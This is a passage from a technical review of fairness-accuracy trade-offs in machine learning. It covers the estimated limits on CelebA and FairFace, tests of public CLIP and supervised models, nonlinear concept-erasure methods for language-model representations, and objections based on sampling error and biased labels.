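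The same rows give a rough idea of U-FaTE's error. If there is no trade-off on FairFace, the highest attainable accuracy should be the same for every fairness criterion. The DST estimates range from 94.39% to 97.93%, so at least one would be about 3.5 points too low. If there is a trade-off, single points cannot describe it.

Dehdashtian and colleagues also rank the methods by their distance from each curve. The formula divides the differences in unfairness and accuracy by a maximum for each, then weights them equally. Their numbers match a maximum of 1.70 for EOD, which is the worst method's gap, and 100% for accuracy. A one-point difference in EOD therefore counts almost 60 times as much as a one-point difference in accuracy. The HSIC method is slightly closer to the DST than standard adversarial training, at 0.445 against 0.448, because its EOD is 0.01 points lower and its 2.4-point lower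 accuracy hardly affects the score.

How well the older methods were tuned may also affect the results. Tan, Hu and Zhang found in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) that the choice of optimizer and learning rate changes both accuracy and fairness, and that many fairness methods do not reliably beat a well-tuned ordinary model. Dehdashtian and colleagues describe varying λ and the random seed, but they do not describe tuning the optimizer and learning rate for each method.

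### The test of public models

The larger experiment covers models that were public by early 2024. More than 100 of them are CLIP models, a type that OpenAI introduced in 2021 and that learns from photographs and their captions. A CLIP model can classify a new photograph without further training, which researchers call zero-shot use, by comparing it with a caption for each possible answer and picking the closest caption. The other 900 or more are image models from the PyTorch Image Models library, most of which learned from labelled photographs. Dehdashtian and colleagues trained a logistic classifier on the features that each of these supervised models produces. The tasks were again cheekbones on CelebA and sex on FairFace.

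On CelebA, every CLIP model was far from the DST, mainly because its accuracy was low. Dehdashtian and colleagues suggest this is because captions rarely mention high cheekbones. The comparison is also uneven, since only U-FaTE was trained on the cheekbone labels. On FairFace, the CLIP models were accurate, and two models trained on OpenAI's data came closest to both curves for EOD.

Supervised models did better on CelebA. The best of them, pre-trained on OpenAI's data or on the large labelled collection ImageNet-22K, reached the DST, but only at high levels of unfairness, with EOD and EOOD above 11% and DPV above 20%. All 1,000 models were ready-made and had no fairness training for these tasks, so the distances do not show how close a fair encoder could get using the same features.

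Unfairness increases to the right on the paper's plots, so a positive correlation between accuracy and EOD means that more accurate models are less fair. Dehdashtian and colleagues report this pattern for CLIP models on FairFace under all three criteria. For supervised models on CelebA, they report a strong positive correlation between accuracy and both EOD and EOOD, but then write that the more accurate models are also fairer, which contradicts the plots' axes. The large gaps of the best models suggest that more accurate models are less fair. The direction is less clear for supervised models on FairFace. Dehdashtian and colleagues describe accuracy and fairness as rising together, and the models pre-trained on OpenAI's data and ImageNet-22K did have higher accuracy and lower unfairness than others.

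Less accurate models can appear fair because they fail equally often for every group. A classifier that answers "yes" to every photograph has an EOD, EOOD and DPV of zero. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports a realistic case from face verification, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. One model had an error rate of 49%, close to chance, and also the smallest ethnicity gap on one dataset. But the most accurate model in that comparison had the smallest gender gap on another dataset, so a more accurate model is not always less fair.

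The paper's main finding about pre-training data is that CLIP models trained on a collection called CommonPool tended to be fairer but less accurate, while those trained on DataComp were more accurate and, on FairFace, less fair. According to *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026), CommonPool is unfiltered web data and DataComp is a filtered subset of it. The CommonPool models may therefore look fairer only because they learned less.

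A later study, *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025), supports the broader claim that pre-training data matters, but not the advantage of CommonPool. It examined 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets and measured whether each model places words and images for one social group closer to pleasant concepts than those for another. The training dataset predicted this bias, while architecture, model size and dataset size had no significant effect. Relative to a reference dataset, CommonPool raised bias by 0.399 and DataComp by 0.360, in units of the test's effect size. This measure differs from EOD, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other.

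Dehdashtian and colleagues also conclude that larger datasets can sometimes improve both accuracy and fairness. Size alone does not ensure this. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) cites research in which training CLIP models on a web collection of 2 billion images, instead of one of 400 million, doubled their gender skew.

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2024 test with the same curves on newer models. Boddeti still used the original results in a later talk at Stony Brook University, *Towards a Science of Trustworthy AI*. The closest update is the study by Tan and colleagues, although they did not estimate any limits. They tested recent models that answer questions about images, including the Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 4 families, and found that these models still treat groups unequally and that larger models are only slightly fairer.

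### Models above the estimated limit

On FairFace, a few supervised models had a better combination of accuracy and EOOD than the estimated DST. Dehdashtian and colleagues place them in the region "possible with extra data" because they had been trained on large outside datasets such as LAION and ImageNet-22K.

But a pre-trained model still predicts from the same photograph, so its output is a function of X, and the DST is supposed to be the best trade-off that any function of X can achieve. Extra photographs can help a developer find a better function, but they do not raise that limit. Only a new kind of input can raise it, as knowledge of S does when X = Y + S. The formal definition restricts the encoder to a chosen class of functions, so a model outside that class could exceed the curve. But then the curve depends on the experimenter's choice of architecture as well as on the data.

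Two explanations remain. These models may have learned something from the outside data that U-FaTE could not learn from FairFace alone, or U-FaTE may not have reached the best trade-off that FairFace allows. Either way, the estimated curve is too low. The second explanation is plausible because the extractor is a small part of ResNet-18 and starts from random weights. Dehdashtian and colleagues also acknowledge that U-FaTE has no guarantee of convergence or optimality and that its curves are probably suboptimal. Running U-FaTE on the features of the pre-trained models would help distinguish between the two explanations.

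Dehdashtian and colleagues also fitted the curves on all available samples, with no separate test set, so that a difference between training and test data would not lower the estimated limit. This pushes the estimates in the opposite direction, because a network can partly memorize its training examples and then be more accurate and fairer on them than it would be on new people. The researchers do not state whether the competing methods had the same advantage.

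The appendix lists 182,637 training images for CelebA, which has more than 200,000, and 86,744 for FairFace, which has 108,501 according to *From Global to Local* (2025). Some images may therefore have been left out of the fit, but the paper reports no separate results for them.

Sampling error also limits the precision of the curves. The 86,744 photographs are spread about evenly over seven races and two sexes, so each combination has roughly 6,000. At 96% accuracy, two groups of that size that a model treats identically would typically differ by about 0.3 percentage points by chance. The DST estimate's EOD of 0.263 on FairFace is no larger than that, so its true gap could be zero or somewhat higher. In *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026), Sharma, Koç and colleagues use separate parts of the data to set decision thresholds and measure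 the results, and they bound the error of their estimates.

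## Is the measured cost inherent? Evidence and objections, 2024-2026

In his Stony Brook talk, Boddeti says one of his aims is to "prove the trade-off is inherent, not a limitation of current methods". An estimated curve can't prove this on its own. U-FaTE isn't guaranteed to find the best trade-off, so a better method could still show that part of the measured trade-off was avoidable. Most of the newer evidence comes from methods that alter the representations of existing models.

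FairerCLIP, which Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti presented at the ICLR conference in 2024, is a practical method built on the kernel solver. Because CLIP models compare photographs with captions, information about sex or race can enter through either the images or the text. FairerCLIP learns one kernel function for each and updates the two alternately in closed form. It trained 4 to 10 times faster than earlier methods for the same purpose, but its speed is not evidence about where the limit lies.

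### Erasure without the normality assumption

Concept erasure removes information about one attribute from an existing model's representations. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) applied it to language models in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (NeurIPS 2025). Here the input X is the list of numbers that a model such as BERT computes from the text, rather than the text itself.

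The 2022 formula guarantees independence only if Z is roughly normal. Akbari and colleagues point out that other kernel methods for erasure have the same weakness. These methods remove what a linear adversary could find among a kernel's functions, but an adversary that transforms those functions again may still recover the attribute. Obliviator therefore minimizes the full HSIC between Z and S, which means giving up the closed-form solution.

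Obliviator works in rounds of two steps:

1. A small neural network turns the current representation X_i into Z. Gradient descent trains it to minimize HSIC(Z, S) − a HSIC(Z, X) − b HSIC(Z, X_i) − c HSIC(Z, Y), where X is the original representation and a, b and c are weights.
2. An eigenvalue problem finds the functions of Z that covary most with X, X_i and Y, among those that have no covariance with any transformation of S. Their values become the input to the next round.

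When task labels are unavailable, the terms in Y disappear, and the terms in X and X_i must preserve the useful information. Akbari and colleagues keep the X and X_i terms even when they have labels. HSIC combines every kind of dependence into one number, so training may discard a weak link with Y that shows up more strongly through X.

The constraint in step 2 is mean independence, as in the 2022 paper, but now imposed exactly. The HSIC penalty in step 1 covers the kinds of dependence that this constraint misses. Repeating the steps also matters, because when Akbari and colleagues trained a single network on the same loss, the adversary's accuracy fell at first and then oscillated above chance.

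They tested Obliviator on three datasets. Bias in Bios contains short biographies, where the target is the person's profession, one of 28, and the sensitive attribute is gender. DIAL-Sentiment and DIAL-Mention contain tweets in African-American or Standard American English, and the researchers treat dialect as a label for race. The target in DIAL-Sentiment is whether a tweet is happy or sad, and in DIAL-Mention it is whether the tweet mentions another user.

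For each erased representation, Akbari and colleagues trained ten adversaries (three neural networks and seven support vector machines) and reported the highest accuracy. This was sensible because, after one single-step erasure, the neural networks did no better than chance while a support vector machine still recovered the attribute with about 80% accuracy.

With task labels and a BERT model fine-tuned on the task, Obliviator reduced the adversaries to about chance on all three datasets. The best rival method left them 12 points above chance on DIAL-Mention, 13 on DIAL-Sentiment and 14 on Bias in Bios. Without fine-tuning or task labels, the gaps were 12, 9 and 8 points. The rivals' curves end before full erasure, so they don't show how much accuracy is lost by reaching it.

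Removing the last few points of the adversary's accuracy takes the most computation. On the fine-tuned Bias in Bios representations, lowering it from 99.4% to 70% took 43 seconds, but lowering it from 63% to chance took 93 minutes.

### What the cost of erasure depends on

On the two DIAL tasks, erasing race with the help of task labels hardly reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell more on Bias in Bios, and the size of the drop depended on the language model. GPT-2 gave about the same trade-off curve as BERT, while Llama-3.2-1B gave a better one. With DeepSeek-LLM-7B and task labels, profession accuracy had fallen only mildly when erasure was complete.

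Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is a "diagnostic" of what a particular model has learned, and "not necessarily an inherent real-world link". They attribute the improvement to more capable models separating gender from profession more cleanly. That is plausible, but the representations also differ in length, from 768 numbers for BERT and GPT-2 to 4,096 for DeepSeek, and the experiment does not separate the effect of capability from that of length.

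This conclusion seems to conflict with the 2024 paper, which treats trade-offs as properties of the data, and with a slide in Boddeti's talk that calls the cost of non-linear erasure "unavoidable". Specifying X mostly resolves the conflict.

In the earlier example, Y and S are independent and X is their sum. One language model could represent a text as that sum and another as the pair (Y, S). An encoder given the pair can drop S and still predict Y perfectly. For the same texts, demographic parity would lower accuracy by 25 points with the sum but not at all with the pair.

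Each representation therefore has its own data-space trade-off, which can be no better than the trade-off for the text itself. Replacing BERT with DeepSeek changes X, so it can change how much accuracy is lost by requiring fairness.

The label-space trade-off is the same for every language model. Professions in Bias in Bios differ in their gender mix, so a representation that revealed everyone's profession would also reveal something about gender. Fully erasing gender therefore keeps accuracy below 100% for any model. "Unavoidable" is correct in this sense, but the cap may be higher than the accuracy real classifiers reach anyway. Akbari and colleagues do not calculate the cap, so their curves do not show how much of BERT's lost accuracy is inherent in the task.

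The talk also compares the curves with and without task labels to the label-space and data-space trade-offs. This comparison is loose because both encoders take only X as input when they process a new text, so they have the same data-space limit. The gap between their curves shows how much the labels help the search.

The sample used for erasure also matters. In another experiment, Akbari and colleagues varied the share of African-American English among happy tweets and gave the sad tweets the reverse mix. They took the representations from DeepMoji, a model trained to predict emoji, and ran Obliviator without task labels.

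| Share of African-American English among happy tweets | Sentiment accuracy before erasure | Sentiment accuracy with the race adversary at 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

Akbari and colleagues attribute the growing loss of accuracy to an estimation problem, since a skewed sample misrepresents the dependence between race and sentiment in the population. But within the skewed sample, race and sentiment do depend on each other. At 80% skew, an adversary who knew only a tweet's sentiment could guess race with 80% accuracy, so an encoder that hides race must also hide much of the sentiment. If happy and sad tweets are equally common, then by the argument from the loan example, accuracy on such data cannot exceed 70% under perfect parity. A developer who fits an eraser to an unrepresentative sample may therefore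 lose accuracy because of a dependence that does not exist among the people who will use the system.

### A better curve from a different objective

In October 2026, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, who are outside Boddeti's group, reported a better trade-off on the same benchmarks in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. They accept minimizing HSIC but object to maximizing it as a proxy for the information that Z keeps about X.

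Simai and colleagues' proof relies on the fact that HSIC depends on the scale of Z. Dividing every coordinate of Z by 1,000 loses no information, since multiplying by 1,000 recovers Z. But the division brings all the similarity scores between values of Z close to 1, and HSIC close to 0. By rescaling in this way, they construct two pairs of variables with the same HSIC but different amounts of shared information.

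Obliviator normalizes its representations, which rules out this simple trick. But HSIC still depends on the choice of kernel, and may favour representations that suit the kernel over those that keep the most information. This objection applies less to the 2022 formula because it requires the coordinates of Z to be uncorrelated and equal in variance. Simai and colleagues note that Obliviator's normalization does not enforce such a condition.

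Their alternative is an autoencoder. An encoder turns X into Z, and a decoder tries to rebuild X from Z and S together. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a multiple of HSIC(Z, S). Because the decoder receives S separately, Z has no need to carry it. If Z is a function of X and independent of S, then

I(X; Z) = H(X | S) − H(X | Z, S).

I(X; Z) is the information that Z carries about X. H(X | S) is the uncertainty about X that remains when S is known, and H(X | Z, S) is what remains when Z is known too. The encoder cannot change H(X | S), so it keeps the most information by making X as predictable as possible from Z and S, which is the goal of reconstruction.

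On Bias in Bios with BERT, a classifier on the unmodified representations predicts profession with about 80.5% accuracy. The autoencoder's profession accuracy, achieved without profession labels, was about 74% when the adversary's accuracy on gender was about 56%, close to chance. Obliviator's was about 61% with those labels and 56% without them. Changing the method cut the loss from roughly 20 points to between 6 and 7, so most of Obliviator's loss on this benchmark was not inherent.

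The difference was smaller on DIAL-Sentiment. At a DPV near 0.03, the autoencoder reached about 69% accuracy, compared with 67% for Obliviator with task labels and 60% without them.

Some of the advantage over Obliviator may come from the test set-up. Simai and colleagues trained Obliviator on batches of 16,384 examples in their timing tests, but Akbari and colleagues had found that it worked better when trained on all the data at once. If the accuracy tests also used batches of that size, they may understate Obliviator's performance.

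The autoencoder also does not fully erase race from Z. In samples of 1,000 held-out tweets, a statistical test never detected dependence between Z and race. In samples of 5,000, it detected dependence in 10 of 20 samples on DIAL-Sentiment and 13 of 20 on DIAL-Mention.

Simai and colleagues prove that a representation Z is as informative as possible when it allows perfect reconstruction and is independent of the sensitive attribute S. The proof assumes that the data X is generated from S and a factor U, which contains everything else and is independent of S. Any target that depends only on U then has equal base rates in every group, and an encoder can keep all of U while removing S. The guarantee therefore covers cases in which fairness requires no inherent loss of accuracy for such a target. It doesn't establish how large the loss is when the target and S are related.

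Their simulation is more informative on that point. They gave U three coordinates and gradually tied one to S. The adversary stayed near chance throughout, the two free coordinates remained almost fully recoverable, and only the tied coordinate became harder to recover.

### Limits on perfect erasure

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that a Z that carries no information about S can carry at most H(X | S) about X, whatever method produces it. Suppose representations in group A are x₁ or x₂ and those in group B are x₃ or x₄, with all four equally likely. X carries two bits, one of which identifies the group. An encoder that merges x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄ keeps only the other bit, and no encoder that removes all information about the group can keep more.

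The paper shows how to reach the limit when the groups' distributions are the same up to a relabelling of values, and describes it as unreachable otherwise. But an encoder that may randomize can also reach it in some other cases. Suppose x₃ and x₄ have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 within group B. Let Z take the values a, b and c with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 in both groups. In group A, x₁ always gives a, while x₂ gives b or c. In group B, x₄ always gives c, while x₃ gives a or b. Z is then independent of the group, but anyone who knows both Z and the group can recover X, which meets the paper's condition for reaching the limit.

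The limit is on information about X, not on task accuracy. In the earlier case of four equally likely values, suppose Y is 1 for x₁ and x₄ and 0 for x₂ and x₃. An encoder that merges x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄ makes Z useless for predicting Y, while one that merges x₁ with x₄ and x₂ with x₃ allows perfect predictions. Both encoders reach the limit, but a method without task labels, such as the autoencoder, isn't guaranteed to find the useful one.

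The theory also assumes a finite set of possible representations and no overlap between the groups' values. Applying it to a real language model requires estimating each group's distribution, which is difficult with thousands of dimensions. Newer methods remain subject to the same limits, as Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *KINDER* for their kernel-based eraser.

### Sampling error

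All the measured curves come from finite samples, so some of their differences may be due to chance. Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, demonstrate this on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. They evaluated the same trained model on two test samples, and one curve looked less fair than the other at accuracies between 62% and 66%.

Their remedy is to put confidence intervals around the curve. They train a single network that takes the trade-off weight as an extra input, so it can produce the whole curve without retraining. They then measure its accuracy and unfairness on separate data. For accuracy, one valid margin of error is

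δ = √(ln(2/α) / 2n),

where n is the number of held-out people and 1 − α is the confidence level. At 95% confidence, the margin is 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 people and 1.4 points for 10,000. Fairness gaps are harder to pin down because each group's rate uses only part of the sample.

The best reply to this objection is that the largest differences are too big to be sampling noise in a test set of reasonable size. With 10,000 test examples, the 13-point difference between the autoencoder and Obliviator on Bias in Bios would be far outside the margin of error, though the 2-point difference on DIAL-Sentiment would not.

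Intervals do not remove the problem of imperfect training. The upper end is the most unfairness that the best model should have at a given accuracy, and it follows from what the trained network achieved. The lower end also depends on how far that network is from the best one, and more test data cannot reveal that distance.

Someone choosing an intervention should therefore compute intervals on held-out data from the intended setting. If two methods' intervals overlap heavily, stability or running cost is a better basis for choosing between them than a small difference in the curves.

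### Biased labels

Another objection is that accuracy measures agreement with recorded labels, which may be unfair. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) gives the example of US lenders that denied loans to qualified Black applicants. *How to be fair?* (2024) calls the trade-off false when both fairness and accuracy are measured on biased data.

The loan example shows how the loss of accuracy can become a gain. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in each group would repay, but the records wrongly mark 20 of group B's good applicants as bad. The recorded repayment rates are again 0.60 and 0.40.

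| Predictor | Accuracy against the records | Accuracy against the truth | DPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the records | 100% | 90% | 0.20 |
| Accepts everyone who would repay | 90% | 100% | 0 |

Parity lowers accuracy by 10 points when measured against the records but raises it by 10 points when measured against the truth. Testing for equal opportunity does not reveal the error in the records if those same records define who deserves a loan. A predictor that copies the records has a recorded EOD of 0, although it rejects a third of group B's good applicants and none of group A's. This weakens the 2024 paper's case for preferring EOD to DPV when labels are unreliable.

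Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) proved a general version of this point in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* There are always ideal distributions on which a classifier is both fair and as accurate as possible, even though the same classifier shows a trade-off on the recorded data.

In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) tested the idea on a dataset of 856 school students. They trained models on people's guesses about how the students would perform, then evaluated them against both the guesses and the students' actual results. A trade-off appeared when they scored accuracy against the guesses, but fairness and accuracy improved together when they used the actual results. The dataset is small, and they note that the actual results probably contain some bias too.

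The best reply is that the cost of parity disappears only if the true outcome is equally common in every group. Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Throw It Away!*, assume this for a target such as a student's potential, but acknowledge that it may not hold for every target. It does not hold for employment across age groups, which is one of the tasks in Boddeti's experiments. Many older people have retired, and better labels would not remove that difference.

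The origin of the labels therefore matters as much as the shape of the curve to someone choosing an intervention. If the labels record past human judgments, the apparent loss of accuracy may be a correction, so even a small sample is worth checking against real outcomes. If they record the outcome itself, more of the loss is likely to be real. Checking can be difficult because a lender, for example, never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

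Even correct labels do not show how decisions affect people. Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026), in *First-See-Then-Design*, recalculated the trade-off on the German credit data using the lender's expected profit and the applicants' benefit. Policies with the best balance of accuracy and equal opportunity were often not the best by these measures. The lender's loss of utility also depended on the definition of fairness. When the aim was to help the worst-off group as much as possible, lending policies with a separate threshold for each group kept about 98% of the lender's maximum utility. Eliminating unfairness left the lender with less than 75% when the aim was equal benefit for all groups.
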